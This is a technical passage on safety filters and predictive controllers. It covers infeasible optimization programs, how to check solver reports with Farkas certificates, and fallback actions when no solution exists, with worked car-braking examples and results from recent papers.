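Leaving a constraint out makes the program easier to solve but removes the protection that constraint provides. The researchers simulated an aircraft with limits on roll rate, sideslip and sideways acceleration. A filter that enforced only the roll-rate and sideslip limits met both, but sideways acceleration reached 0.00975 g, above its 0.008 g limit. A filter that enforced all three limits kept the acceleration to 0.00771 g with the same two control inputs. The aircraft model was nonlinear, so the proofs for linear plants don't cover this result.

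### What a learned model adds to the constraint

If engineers learn the plant from data, they don't know $\dot h$ exactly. Castañeda, Choi and colleagues (2021), in *Pointwise Feasibility of Gaussian Process-based Safety-Critical Control under Model Uncertainty*, fit a Gaussian process to the error in the nominal model's prediction of $\dot h$. They then require the barrier condition to hold at the pessimistic end of the confidence band:

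$$\dot h_{\text{nominal}}(x,u) + \mu(x,u) - \beta\sigma(x,u) + \alpha h(x) \ge 0.$$

The correction $\mu$ is linear in the action, but $\sigma$ is the square root of a quadratic expression in it. This turns the quadratic program into a second-order cone program, which belongs to a larger class of convex problems that solvers can still handle reliably. If the problem is feasible and the assumptions behind the band hold, its solution meets the true barrier condition with probability at least $1-\delta$.

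The width of the band depends on the action, so a stronger action can also bring more uncertainty. With the stopping-distance barrier and a decay constant of 1, the car at 40 m has to brake at 4 m/s². If the only uncertainty is how much deceleration a brake command produces, and the band allows for a shortfall of a fraction $r$, the required command is $4/(1-r)$. That is 5 m/s² for a shortfall of 20% and 8 m/s² for 50%. The program becomes infeasible once $r$ exceeds one third, because the required command is then above the brake limit of 6 m/s². If $r$ is 1 or more, no command is enough, however strong the brakes, although the real car could stop in each case.

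The theoretical value of $\beta$ makes this problem severe. Castañeda and colleagues use

$$\beta = \sqrt{2\eta^2 + 300\,\kappa\,\ln^3\!\big((N+1)/\delta\big)},$$

where $\eta$ bounds the norm of the unknown function, $N$ is the number of data points and $\kappa$ measures how much the data could reveal about the function. With 99 data points, 95% confidence and a $\kappa$ of only 1, $\beta$ is at least 363. The car's program would then be feasible only if the standard deviation of the estimated brake effect were below about 0.1%. The common shortcut of setting $\beta$ to 2 or 3 gives a solution far more often, but without the proof.

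Castañeda and colleagues derive necessary and sufficient conditions for the program to have a solution at a given state, and suggest them as a starting point for working out what data a safe controller needs. Data without any hard braking, for example, would leave $\sigma$ large for the actions that an emergency requires. *Learning High-Order Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Control with Gaussian Processes* (2024) extends the approach to high-order barriers and analyses feasibility in the same way. Such conditions apply to one state at a time, so they don't show that the program will still have a solution at the next one.

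When an error bound shrinks during operation, infeasibility is most likely at the start. In *Reach-Stabilize Control of Control-Affine Systems with Unknown Affine Parameters*, Dorsey, Garg and Goel (2026) study plants with unknown constant parameters. Their controller enforces a barrier condition for safety and a similar condition for convergence to a goal, each with a margin proportional to the current error bound. The margins are largest before any data arrives, so meeting the conditions takes the most control effort then. The proof assumes that the controller's optimization problem always has a solution. In a simulation that started inside the safe set, a controller without margins that used a wrong parameter value exited the set after 4.5 seconds, while the one with margins stayed inside.

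Dorsey and colleagues treat the safety and progress conditions as hard constraints, so the two can conflict. The standard program that Castañeda and colleagues build on has a slack variable only in the convergence condition, so the controller gives up progress before safety.

### Training a controller to avoid infeasibility

Engineers can also train a controller to avoid states where the program has no solution. BarrierNet is a neural-network layer that solves a barrier quadratic program whose decay constants the network learns. In *Feasibility-aware Learning of Robust Temporal Logic Controllers using BarrierNet* (2025), Liu, Liu and colleagues let these constants change during a run and added a feasibility margin to the training objective. In their main test, a simulated robot had to reach two regions within set times, avoid two obstacles and keep its acceleration within limits. They gave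 each run a score that is positive only if the robot does all of this.

The best average score was about 0.45 with constants that stayed fixed during a run, 0.6 with changing constants, and 0.7 with changing constants and the feasibility margin. The score stayed positive throughout training with the margin, but without it the score was negative at some points because the robot exceeded its acceleration limits. In ten test runs, several paths went through an obstacle with fixed constants, and none did with the other two versions.

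Liu and colleagues prove that the program has a solution whenever the margin is positive, but their proof relies on raising the last decay constant as far as necessary. For the car with the barrier $d - 1.5v$, raising that constant from 1 to 10 kept the program solvable past the last point where the car could stop. The theorem assumes that the margin stays positive, which no permitted braking can ensure for that car. The researchers acknowledge that training only encourages a positive margin. They also left the acceleration limits out of the program during the main stage of training and counted violations in the score, so a conflict with those limits lowered the score instead of producing an infeasible status.

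*FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) removes the solver. One network predicts the worst future harm that would follow from an action. A second network, the filter, is trained to change the proposed action as little as possible, with a penalty for predicted harm above the safe limit. If no action looks safe, the same penalty pushes the filter towards the least harmful one. Because the filter always outputs an action, the controller never returns "no solution".

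They first tested FAITH on a body that had to stay within a fixed distance of the origin. Of 4,096 random starts, a violation was unavoidable from 350. FAITH had no violations from the other starts, and its average peak harm from those 350 matched that of the mathematically optimal controller. They then simulated a humanoid robot with 29 joints that had to keep out of protected regions, and compared FAITH with barrier filters at four decay constants.

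| Filter | Safe while walking | Walking reward | Safe after a push |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.37% | 2,428 | 21.53% |
| Barrier, constant 0 | 99.95% | 2,094 | 84.52% |
| Barrier, constant 0.1 | 99.95% | 2,182 | 83.35% |
| Barrier, constant 1 | 99.71% | 2,362 | 78.56% |
| Barrier, constant 5 | 94.80% | 2,373 | 60.11% |
| FAITH | 99.95% | 2,365 | 85.45% |

The barrier filters use a simplified model in which the robot moves at exactly the commanded velocity. In that model, standing still satisfies the barrier condition everywhere outside the protected regions, so the filters have a solution there even when a push is carrying the real robot into a protected region. FAITH's advantage is clearest in walking, where it matched the best safety rate with a higher reward. After a push, its lead over the best barrier filter was 38 of 4,096 runs, which could be chance. It also earned a lower reward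 there, because the robot sometimes fell away from the protected region instead of keeping its balance.

FAITH is also sensitive to a tuning constant, the maximum penalty for harm. In the test with the simple body, halving this penalty barely changed the safety rate, but cutting it to a quarter of its original value reduced the rate from 100% to 0.01%. Zhang and colleagues state that the learned controller has no formal safety guarantee.

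### A program that was feasible at all 74,590 steps

Vamsi, Zinage and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance*, used a learned model and learned barriers to build a filter for a simulated race car. They recorded the solver's status at 74,590 control steps over 120 episodes, and the program was feasible at every step.

That result follows from how they wrote the program. The actuator limits are hard constraints, but each barrier condition has a slack variable, so the program can violate it and incur a penalty. Any change of steering and throttle that the actuators allow is therefore feasible, as long as each slack is large enough to cover the shortfall in its barrier condition. As the researchers point out, this holds whether or not the learned barrier is accurate. A barrier that labelled every wall as safe would have given the same 74,590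 feasible steps. The count confirms that the solver and the code worked as designed, but by itself it doesn't show whether the controller avoided collisions.

The slack preserves some of the lost information, but a positive value doesn't necessarily mean that the original constraints were infeasible. Because the penalty on slack is quadratic, the solution usually violates an active barrier condition slightly even when the condition could be met. If a condition requires a correction of 1 and slack is weighted 100 times as heavily as correction, the solution has a correction of about 0.99 and a slack of about 0.01. To recover the original warning, an operator would have to solve a second problem that minimizes only the slack.

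The researchers tested each controller for collisions on 200 new track layouts at two speeds. They compared a sampling-based planner alone, with a conventional barrier filter, and with the learned filter, as well as a learned controller with the learned filter.

| Speed | Controller | Finished | Collided | Left the track | Stalled or ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 m/s | Planner alone | 172 | 0 | 1 | 27 |
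| 3.5 m/s | Planner, conventional filter | 122 | 58 | 0 | 20 |
| 3.5 m/s | Learned controller, learned filter | 162 | 3 | 0 | 35 |
| 3.5 m/s | Planner, learned filter | 166 | 0 | 0 | 34 |
| 4.0 m/s | Planner alone | 168 | 7 | 5 | 20 |
| 4.0 m/s | Planner, conventional filter | 55 | 69 | 1 | 75 |
| 4.0 m/s | Learned controller, learned filter | 155 | 1 | 0 | 44 |
| 4.0 m/s | Planner, learned filter | 169 | 0 | 0 | 31 |

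At 4 m/s, adding the learned filter to the planner cut unsafe episodes from 12 to none. With no failures in 200 layouts, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5% at 95% confidence. When the same filter corrected the learned controller, the car collided four times across the two speeds, although the filter's program is solvable at every step. The conventional filter made the planner much less safe because its barrier assumed a simpler car, without tyre slip or motor lag.

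Much of the learned filter's success probably comes from how the researchers defined safety. They labelled a state safe only if at least one of 22 emergency manoeuvres, simulated with the learned model, kept the car clear of obstacles. This rule makes the same correction as replacing $d - 1.5v$ with the stopping-distance barrier. It reclassified as unsafe 0.34% of the states outside obstacles at speeds below 1 m/s, and 4.37% at speeds above 4 m/s.

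At 6 m/s the front tyres reach the limit of their grip, and the learned wall barrier gives the wrong sign for the effect of steering. The program still has a solution, but that solution steers the car into the wall. Vamsi and colleagues conclude that a finer barrier or more emergency manoeuvres wouldn't fix this, and that the filter would need to plan ahead.

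## Checking whether the solver's report is true

The filters and predictive controllers described so far are only as reliable as the solver's answers. Solvers work with rounded numbers and limited time, so they can report "no solution" when one exists or return a plan that breaks a constraint. Checking an answer usually takes far less computation than finding it, so the control software can check most reports itself.

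### What each status supports

The solver status is the code that a solver returns with its answer. Names vary between solvers, but most codes belong to one of five groups.

| Status | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Solved | The plan meets the constraints to within a set tolerance | Whether the remaining violation matters |
| Solved inaccurately | The plan meets only a looser tolerance | Whether a larger violation matters |
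| Infeasible | With valid multipliers, no plan meets the constraints | Without them, whether a solution exists |
| Iteration or time limit | The solver stopped early | Whether a solution exists |
| Numerical error | The calculation broke down | Whether a solution exists |

When a solver fails to return a plan, only a report of "infeasible" can come with a proof that no plan exists. Software shouldn't treat other failures as infeasibility, because they can also happen when a plan exists. In *A Dual Active-Set Solver for Embedded Quadratic Programming Using Recursive LDL^T Updates*, Arnström, Bemporad and Axehill (2021) generated solvable problems with 25 variables and 100 constraints. On some of those most sensitive to rounding, an older solver reached its limit of 250 iterations without finding an acceptable solution.

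Iteration limits may matter most in emergencies. *ODYN* (Rojas, Papatheodorou and colleagues, 2026) compares solvers for robotics, including active-set solvers, which search for the set of constraints that hold with equality at the solution. These solvers can need many iterations when that set changes a lot, as it probably would when an obstacle suddenly appears. Engineers can sometimes establish in advance that a solver won't reach its limit. For the solver that Arnström and colleagues propose, an existing method calculates the most iterations that any problem from a given predictive controller can require.

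A solver that stops early may still have a usable plan. *Sparsity-Promoting Reachability Analysis and Optimization of Constrained Zonotopes* (Robbins, Siefert and Pangborn, 2025) describes a formulation where every intermediate plan already obeys the model and the input limits, provided the plant has no state limits. Further iterations then only lower the objective value. The software can check whether a plan is usable by testing it against the original constraints.

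A "solved" status also needs checking. *OSQP* (Stellato, Banjac and colleagues, 2019) describes a widely used solver for quadratic programs that, by default, accepts constraint violations of up to 0.001 plus 0.001 times the largest constraint value. If that value is a distance of 40 m, the tolerance is 0.041 for every constraint, whatever its units. A "solved" plan could go 4 cm past the obstacle, or require 0.041 m/s² more braking than the car can produce.

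The same tolerance can hide a small conflict between constraints. Suppose a car must brake at 6.005 m/s² or more, but its limit is 6 m/s². Braking at 6.0025 m/s² violates both constraints by 0.0025, which is within the tolerance of about 0.007, so the solver may report "solved" for an infeasible problem. To guard against this, engineers can give the solver limits that are tighter than the true ones by more than the tolerance, then check the plan against the true limits.

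The status "dual infeasible" means that a companion problem, whose unknowns are the multipliers, has no feasible solution. It doesn't show that the original constraints conflict. If the original problem is feasible, its objective can decrease without limit. That can't happen in a convex problem whose variables all have finite bounds, so in such a controller the status points to a mistake in the problem or the solver.

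### Farkas' lemma

For linear constraints, a proof of infeasibility always exists when there is no solution. Write the constraints as $Ax \le b$, where $x$ lists the unknowns. Farkas' lemma states that exactly one of these is true:

- some $x$ satisfies $Ax \le b$;
- some multipliers $\lambda \ge 0$ satisfy $A^\top\lambda = 0$ and $b^\top\lambda < 0$.

If $x$ met every constraint, multiplying each one by its non-negative multiplier and adding the results would give $\lambda^\top A x \le \lambda^\top b$. But the left side is zero and the right side is negative, so no $x$ can meet every constraint.

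The argument that one of them must be true starts with a single unknown. Each constraint is a lower limit on the unknown, an upper limit on it, or a statement that doesn't contain it. If all the statements without the unknown are true, the problem is infeasible only when some lower limit exceeds some upper limit. Adding those two constraints, scaled so that the unknown cancels, gives "0 is at most a negative number".

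With more unknowns, we choose one and pair each of its lower limits with each of its upper limits. Each pair gives an inequality without that unknown. The new inequalities and the old ones that didn't contain it have a solution exactly when the original constraints do. Repeating this removes all the unknowns and leaves only statements of the form "0 is at most this number". If they are all true, a solution exists. If one is false, it is a sum of non-negative multiples of the original constraints, and those multiples are $\lambda$. The number of pairs grows too fast for the method to be practical, but the argument shows that the multipliers exist.

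The car in the previous section gives the simplest case. Let $u$ be its acceleration, which is negative when it brakes. The barrier condition requires $u \le -6.67$ and the brakes require $u \ge -6$, or $-u \le 6$. With multipliers of 1, the sum is

$$u - u \le -6.67 + 6, \quad\text{or}\quad 0 \le -0.67.$$

*Infeasibility detection with primal-dual hybrid gradient for large-scale linear programming* (Applegate, Díaz and colleagues, 2021) includes a small problem that needs unequal multipliers to prove it infeasible. Its constraints are $x + 2y \le 2$, $3x + y \le 2$ and $x + y \ge 2$. Adding twice the first to the second gives $5x + 5y \le 6$, but five times the third gives $5x + 5y \ge 10$. The multipliers 2, 1 and 5 therefore produce the contradiction $0 \le -4$.

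The multipliers are also consistent with the convention that an infeasible problem has infinite cost. Arnström and colleagues show that moving in the direction the multipliers define raises a lower bound on the cost without limit.

### Checking the multipliers

To check a certificate, the user takes $A$ and $b$ from the original problem, confirms that no multiplier is negative, and calculates $A^\top\lambda$ and $b^\top\lambda$.

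In practice $A^\top\lambda$ is rarely exactly zero. Suppose the solver returns multipliers of 1 and 0.9998 for the car. The sum is then

$$0.0002\,u \le -0.6712.$$

Some values of $u$ satisfy the inequality, but no permitted action does, because the car can't brake harder than 6 m/s² and the left side is therefore at least −0.0012.

The same argument works whenever the unknowns have known limits. Let $r = A^\top\lambda$ be the part that failed to cancel, and let $M_i$ be the largest possible size of the unknown $x_i$. The multipliers prove infeasibility if

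$$b^\top\lambda + \sum_i M_i\,|r_i| < 0.$$

The total must be below zero by more than the check's rounding error. For 100 unknowns and 300 constraints, the main calculation takes 30,000 multiplications, which an ordinary processor can finish in well under a millisecond. The proof holds even if the solver stopped early or has a bug. But it concerns only the numbers in the problem, so it can't reveal that an engineer entered a braking limit of 0.6 instead of 6.

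### Finding the constraints that conflict

Constraints with a zero multiplier aren't used in the contradiction, so the remaining constraints are infeasible together without them. In a controller with 300 constraints, this may narrow the diagnosis to a handful, such as a braking limit, an obstacle and one time step. The group can still include constraints that aren't needed for a contradiction, because a solver may combine two separate ones.

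Engineers therefore look for an irreducible infeasible subset (or subsystem). *Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces* (2026) defines it as an infeasible set of constraints in which every smaller subset is feasible. The three constraints in Applegate and colleagues' problem are an example, since any two of them can be satisfied together.

A deletion filter is a common way to find such a subset. It removes the constraints one at a time and solves again after each removal. If the rest is still infeasible, the constraint stays out; otherwise it goes back in. After one pass through the list, the remaining constraints form an irreducible infeasible set.

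The result depends on the order in which the filter tests the constraints. In the earlier conflict, an obstacle requires braking of at least 5 m/s² and a lorry allows at most 3 m/s². Suppose that the car's total braking is the sum of front and rear contributions, each at most 2 m/s². If the filter tests the lorry constraint first, it drops that constraint, because the brakes can supply only 4 m/s² and the problem is still infeasible without it. The filter then returns four constraints, which are the obstacle, the sum and the two brake limits. If it tests the brake limits first, it returns only the obstacle and the lorry. An engineer who saw only the second result might wait for the lorry to leave and find the problem still infeasible.

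An irreducible subset is therefore not necessarily the smallest, although *Multi-Objective Infeasibility Diagnosis for Routing Problems Using Large Language Models* (2025) describes it as such. *Lower Bounds for Minimum-Cardinality Infeasible Subsystems in Mixed-Integer Linear Programs* (2026) points out that one model can have irreducible subsets of very different sizes and that a deletion filter stops at the first it finds. The paper looks for a way to prove that a subset is the smallest, starting from the fact that every infeasible subset must include at least one constraint violated by a given trial solution, whichever solution is tried. For the car, braking at 3 m/s², split evenly, violates only the obstacle constraint, so every infeasible subset contains that constraint. The obstacle constraint is feasible by itself, so every infeasible subset has at least two members.

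A deletion filter solves one problem per constraint. With 300 constraints and a millisecond per solve, that takes 0.3 seconds, too slow for most control loops. Starting from the constraints with nonzero multipliers makes it much faster, but diagnosis is usually better left to the analysis afterwards.

#### Explanations from language models

Several recent tools use a language model to turn the list of conflicting constraints into plain language. *OptiChat* (2025) does this for models written in Pyomo, a Python modelling package. It described infeasible models in under a minute. The experts in the study, who also had tools to isolate the conflict, most often reported taking 23 to 55 minutes. *Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces* aims to produce contrastive explanations, which answer questions such as why a plan has one feature instead of another.

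Some tools also try to repair the model, which is risky for a safety constraint. *ORPilot* (2026) describes a tool that writes optimisation models from a user's description. When the solver returns "infeasible", the tool has a language model revise the optimisation model and then tries again. The paper acknowledges that this is counterproductive when the user's requirements conflict, and proposes first separating modelling errors, which justify another attempt, from real conflicts, which the tool should explain to the user before stopping. It also notes that a wrong model can produce an optimal solution, so a successful retry doesn't show that the repair was right. In a safety controller, a tool that keeps rewriting constraints until the solver succeeds would remove the warning, just as shrinking the error bound does.

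*Multi-Objective Infeasibility Diagnosis for Routing Problems Using Large Language Models* makes the related criticism that most existing methods look for the smallest change that restores feasibility and often ignore what the user wanted. For a car, the smallest numerical change might be to move the obstacle constraint by 10 cm, even though the engineer would much prefer to relax a comfort rule by 2 m/s².

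These tools serve planners and modellers who can wait minutes for an answer. An engineer can use them on logged problems, as long as a solver finds the conflicting subset and the language model only explains it. The engineer can then compare the explanation with the constraints.

### How a tolerance can cause a false report

First-order solvers such as OSQP take many steps that each take little computation, which suits fast controllers, but their answers are approximate. When a problem is infeasible, OSQP's successive answers never converge, but the change from one step to the next converges to the multipliers of a certificate of infeasibility.

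Stellato and colleagues test each change against a tolerance, by default 0.0001. With the largest multiplier scaled to 1, no entry of $A^\top\lambda$ may exceed 0.0001 in size, and $b^\top\lambda$ must be −0.0001 or less. Now consider the single constraint

$$0.00001\,x \ge 1.$$

A multiplier of 1 leaves 0.00001 uncancelled, which is within the tolerance, and gives $b^\top\lambda = -1$. The test therefore accepts this multiplier as a certificate of infeasibility, even though $x = 100{,}000$ solves the problem.

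The rejected solution is large because the multiplier proves that any solution must have $x$ of at least 1/0.00001, or 100,000. If $x$ is a motor current that can't exceed 1,000 amps, the report of no solution is correct under that limit. In general, passing the test proves only that the sizes of the unknowns in any solution add up to at least 1. Lowering the tolerance doesn't improve this guarantee, because both conditions use the same tolerance.

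Rescaling removes the false report. Multiplying the constraint by 100,000 turns it into $x \ge 100{,}000$. The uncancelled part is then 1, far above the tolerance, so the test rejects the certificate. Measuring $x$ in units of 100,000 has the same effect. OSQP also rescales problems internally to speed up its calculation, but it applies the infeasibility test to the original numbers, so engineers have to rescale the constraint before passing it to the solver. A good rule is to choose units in which typical values and coefficients are close to 1.

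Tolerances also affect how quickly a true report arrives. Applegate and colleagues compared three sources of multipliers in a related first-order method: the change between steps, the current values divided by the number of steps, and a scaled average of all the values so far. In the worst case, the error in the first falls as one over the square root of the number of steps, and the errors in the other two fall as one over the number of steps. Reducing the error a hundredfold therefore takes about 10,000 times as many steps with the first and 100 times as many with the others. On some linear programs, however, the change between steps becomes accurate much sooner. They recommend testing all three and suggest that solvers like OSQP, which tested only the change between steps, add the other two.

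### Certificates that use the limits on the variables

Like the check above, recent solvers build the limits on the unknowns into the infeasibility test. Robbins and colleagues scale every unknown to lie between −1 and 1 and write the remaining constraints as equations. If two such unknowns must add up to 2.5, there is no solution, because their sum can only lie between −2 and 2. The solver makes the same comparison for a weighted sum of the equations, and if the required value lies outside the possible range, the problem is infeasible. The user doesn't have to set a tolerance, and the test is exact apart from rounding.

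For many problems, their method found a certificate after a single iteration. They prove that it eventually finds one if the cost curves upwards in every direction that the equations leave free. Engineers who only want to know whether a solution exists can choose a simple quadratic cost that meets this condition. They can use the method, for example, to prove that a plant can't reach an unsafe region. "Infeasible" then means "safe", as in Holaza and colleagues' search for dangerous starting states, so an exact test is especially valuable.

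*GPU-Accelerated Algorithm Hedging for Linear and Quadratic Programming* (Baicev, Park and colleagues, 2026) adds a similar test to a new version of OSQP for graphics processors. The test multiplies each uncancelled term by the limit on its unknown and requires the total to be negative.

| Limit on $x$ in $0.00001\,x \ge 1$ | Total in the new test | Result at a tolerance of 0.0001 | True answer |
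|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −0.99 | Infeasible | Infeasible |
| 1,000,000 | 9 | Not a certificate | Feasible |
| None | −1 | Infeasible | Feasible |

The last row shows that the false report reappears if the engineer gives no limit. When every unknown has a finite limit and every multiplier has the correct sign, the test is exact apart from rounding.

The candidate multipliers require no extra computation, because the solver already calculates them at each step. In the limit, they also show how far the problem is from being feasible. For the car that needs 6.67 m/s² of braking but can brake at only 6 m/s², that distance is 0.67 m/s², which is much more informative to an operator than the status alone.

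Baicev and colleagues prove that the candidates converge to a certificate if the solver keeps a fixed step size and never restarts. Their software restarts and changes its step size, so the proof doesn't cover a whole run. This gap affects only whether and when a certificate appears. Any multipliers that pass the exact test are a proof, however the solver reached them.

The solver also runs several variants of its algorithm on the same problem and stops when one meets the criteria. On one benchmark set, this made it up to five times faster than a single variant. It can also solve many problems at once if they share matrices, so engineers could use it to recheck thousands of logged problems from a linear predictive controller.

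Not every fast solver provides such a proof. Rojas and colleagues write that PROXQP, a solver designed for robotics, does not yet give strong guarantees of exact infeasibility certificates. Engineers who want to use "no solution" as a warning should check whether a solver guarantees these certificates before choosing it.

### When no ordinary certificate exists

Robust design problems are often semidefinite programs, in which a matrix built from the unknowns must have no negative eigenvalues. Some of these problems are infeasible but have no certificate of the usual kind. The standard example asks for a number $x$ such that

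$$\begin{pmatrix} x & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

has no negative eigenvalue. The determinant is −1 for every $x$, so one eigenvalue is always negative and the problem is infeasible. But if the 0 were 0.00000001, $x = 100{,}000{,}000$ would solve it. Problems like this, which have no solution but come arbitrarily close to having one, are called weakly infeasible.

For such a problem, the multipliers form a matrix $Z$ that must have no negative eigenvalues. The weighted sum of the entries is $Z_{11}x + 2Z_{12}$. For a certificate, $Z_{11}$ must be zero so that $x$ cancels, and $2Z_{12}$ must be negative. But a matrix with no negative eigenvalues and a zero on its diagonal has only zeros in that row, so $Z_{12}$ is also zero and no certificate exists.

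Liu and Pataki (2015), in *Exact duals and short certificates of infeasibility and weak infeasibility*, show that a proof in several steps always exists. Here it takes two steps, because the zero on the diagonal forces the whole second row to be zero, but that row contains a 1. They also generated 800 infeasible problems with 10-by-10 matrices and counted how many each solver identified. Half were certain to be weakly infeasible, and the others could be weakly or strongly infeasible. In half of each group, they disguised the structure by mixing the equations and rotating the matrices.

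| Solver | Either kind, plain (of 200) | Either kind, disguised (of 200) | Weakly infeasible, plain (of 200) | Weakly infeasible, disguised (of 200) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeDuMi | 187 | 127 | 1 | 0 |
| SDPT3 | 110 | 101 | 0 | 0 |
| MOSEK | 163 | 117 | 11 | 0 |
| SeDuMi with preprocessing | 200 | 127 | 200 | 0 |

When the solvers failed, they mostly returned an error status. The few correct reports on weakly infeasible problems included inaccurate certificates, because no exact certificate exists for these problems. Preprocessing, which looks for shortcuts like the zero on the diagonal, solved every plain problem but none of the disguised weakly infeasible ones.

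Calculating with more digits helps only a little. Pataki and Touzov (2021) built another 80 weakly infeasible problems in *An echelon form of weakly infeasible semidefinite programs and bad projections*. MOSEK identified none of them, and a solver that calculates to about 200 decimal places identified 22, all of them small. Pataki and Touzov also warn that even the best solvers often mistake such problems for feasible ones. Researchers constructed all these problems to be difficult, so the failure rates don't apply to typical control designs, but the results show that a numerical error during design can mean that the problem is infeasible.

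Limits on the unknowns help here too, because weak infeasibility can't occur when every unknown has a finite limit. If $x$ can't exceed 1,000, the matrix

$$Z = \begin{pmatrix} 0.001 & -1 \\ -1 & 1000 \end{pmatrix}$$

is an ordinary certificate. It requires $0.001x - 2 \ge 0$, so $x$ would have to be at least 2,000. The entries of $Z$ range from 0.001 to 1,000, and a looser limit would spread them further and make rounding errors worse, so engineers should use the tightest limit they can justify.

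### Nonlinear problems

Farkas' lemma doesn't cover curved constraints in general. Solvers for nonlinear predictive control usually search locally, taking steps that reduce the constraint violation and stopping when no small step reduces it further. They may then return a code such as "locally infeasible", which doesn't prove that the problem has no solution.

Suppose a solver has to solve $x^3 - 3x + 3 = 0$ and starts from $x = 2$, where the left side is 5. Moving to $x = 1$ reduces it to 1. Any small step from there increases it, so the search can stop at $x = 1$ and report no solution. But the equation has a root near $x = -2.10$. To reach it, the solver would have to cross $x = -1$, where the left side is 5 again.

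If the plant limits $x$ to between −2 and 2, the left side never falls below 1 and the problem really is infeasible. From the same starting point, the solver can stop at the same place and report the same status, so an operator can't use that status to tell the two cases apart.

Many nonlinear solvers solve a series of quadratic programs that replace the curved constraints with straight-line approximations. At $x = 1$ the curve is flat, so its approximation is the constant 1 and the subproblem requires $1 = 0$. The quadratic solver can return a valid certificate of infeasibility for that subproblem, but the certificate proves nothing about the original equation. The software therefore needs to record which problem each certificate applies to.

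Starting the search from several points helps. A search from $x = -3$ finds the root. If every search fails, that is evidence of infeasibility but not proof. A proof has to cover the whole range, for example by dividing it into pieces and showing that the constraint fails on each. This is usually too slow to do during operation. Linear predictive controllers and the barrier filters that solve quadratic programs avoid local infeasibility because their problems are convex.

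### A check that fits the control deadline

Engineers do much of the work before operation. They choose units that keep typical values near 1, give every unknown a finite limit, and select a solver that returns its multipliers. They measure or calculate the longest solve time, then set a time limit that leaves time for the check and a fallback plan. A controller that acts every 100 milliseconds might allow 60 milliseconds for the solver and 5 for the check.

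At each step, the software then does the following:

1. If the status is "solved" or "solved inaccurately", it puts the plan into the original constraints. It uses the plan only if every violation is smaller than the margin that the engineers reserved.
2. If the status is "infeasible", it checks the signs of the multipliers and calculates $b^\top\lambda + \sum_i M_i|r_i|$ from the original data. If the result is clearly negative, it records the infeasibility as confirmed. Otherwise, it records it as unconfirmed.
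3. If the solver reached a limit or returned an error, the software tests the last plan as in step 1. If that plan fails, it records that feasibility is unknown.
4. For a nonlinear problem, it records "infeasible" as unconfirmed unless the certificate covers the original constraints.
5. Whenever it has no usable plan, it switches to the fallback at once, whether or not it has confirmed the infeasibility.
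6. It saves the state, the constraint data, the status, the multipliers and the solve time.

The engineers can later solve the saved problems again with a slower, more accurate solver. If it finds a valid plan where the first solver reported "infeasible", the report was false, and the scaling and tolerances are the first things to examine. If the problem is still infeasible, they can run a deletion filter to find an irreducible subset of conflicting constraints, which shows which measurements, limits or error bounds to investigate.

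## Acting on a report of no solution

The plant keeps moving after a solver reports "no solution", and its motors, valves or brakes still receive some command at the next step. If engineers haven't chosen that command in advance, the software's default settings determine it.

### What happens by default

When a problem is infeasible, the MPC block in Simulink, a simulation program that many control engineers use, keeps sending its most recent action until the solver succeeds again, unless engineers have used the block's status output to switch to a backup. MathWorks' *Monitoring Optimization Status to Detect Controller Failures* explains this output. A positive number means that the solver found an answer and gives the number of iterations, 0 means that it reached its iteration limit, and −1 means that the problem is infeasible.

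In the page's example, a plant's input and output must both stay between −1 and 1 while a disturbance pushes the output up. The controller lowers the input to its limit of −1, but the output still passes 1. The block reports a status of −1, meaning no solution, from 2.6 to 3.4 seconds, until the disturbance has faded enough for the output to return within its limits. Holding the last action does no harm here because the input is already at the limit that helps most. The block reports no solution only because the engineers changed the output limits from soft, the default, to hard. With soft limits, it would have let the output exceed 1 with a penalty and reported success.

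Holding the last action is dangerous when that action suited a different situation. Suppose a car is coasting at 20 m/s when an obstacle appears 40 m ahead. A filter with the barrier $d - 1.5v$ and a decay constant of 1 requires braking of 6.67 m/s², more than the brakes' 6 m/s², so it has no solution. If the software holds the last action, the car coasts into the obstacle two seconds later at 20 m/s, although full braking would have stopped it in 33.3 m. With a decay constant of 2, the filter first has no solution 0.36 seconds after the obstacle appears, when the brakes are already fully on, so holding the last action stops the car with 3.7 m to spare.

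An unstable plant needs continual correction, so holding any action for long is risky. In the earlier example, the plant's state grows by 1% a step and must stay between −1 and 1. If the state is 0.5 and the last action was −0.1, repeating that action takes the state below zero at the sixth step and below −1 at the fifteenth, even without a disturbance.

### Finishing the last valid plan

When a predictive controller finds no solution, following the rest of its last plan is better than repeating its last action. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Linear model predictive safety certification for learning-based control*, prove that a safety filter can rely on this fallback through any number of consecutive failures.

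Their filter plans states $z_0, \dots, z_N$ and actions $v_0, \dots, v_{N-1}$ for a linear model without disturbances. As in the tube method described earlier, a correction $K(x - z)$ keeps the plant's state $x$ within a fixed band around the plan. The plan leaves room for the band and the corrections, and its last state must be far enough inside a terminal set that the band around it also fits in the set.

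The standard proof of recursive feasibility needs a terminal controller that keeps the plant inside the terminal set. Wabersich and Zeilinger ask only for a known controller that keeps the plant within its limits forever from any state in the set, even if the plant leaves the set on the way. Engineers can therefore use any behaviour that they already know to be safe. But the filter's problem can now become infeasible even when the model is right, so the filter counts failures:

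1. If the solver finds a plan, the filter applies the first action with its correction, stores the plan and sets a counter $j$ to 0.
2. If the solver fails, the filter adds 1 to $j$. While $j$ is at most $N-1$, it applies $v_j + K(x - z_j)$ from the stored plan.
3. Once $j$ reaches $N$, it applies the terminal controller.

The counter starts at $N-1$, so if the first step fails, the filter immediately applies the terminal controller. This is safe if the plant starts in the terminal set. If the plant starts outside both that set and the region where the problem is solvable, the filter provides no guarantee.

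The proof starts at the last successful solve, when the state is within the band around $z_0$. The correction then keeps the state within the band around $z_1$, $z_2$ and so on, whatever the disturbances are. Because the plan left room for the band, the states and actions stay within their limits at each step. After $N$ steps the state is within the band around $z_N$ and therefore in the terminal set, and the terminal controller keeps the plant safe from then on. If the solver succeeds along the way, the filter stores the new plan and the same argument applies from that solve.

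For example, in the plant with 1% growth, the disturbance is at most 0.1 and the correction is −0.51 times the deviation, so the band extends 0.2 on each side. Suppose the plan has three steps, the terminal set runs from −0.5 to 0.5, and the terminal controller is $u = -0.51x$. Suppose also that the disturbance is 0.1 at every step and the solver fails at every step after the first.

| Step | Solver | Planned state | Actual state | Action |
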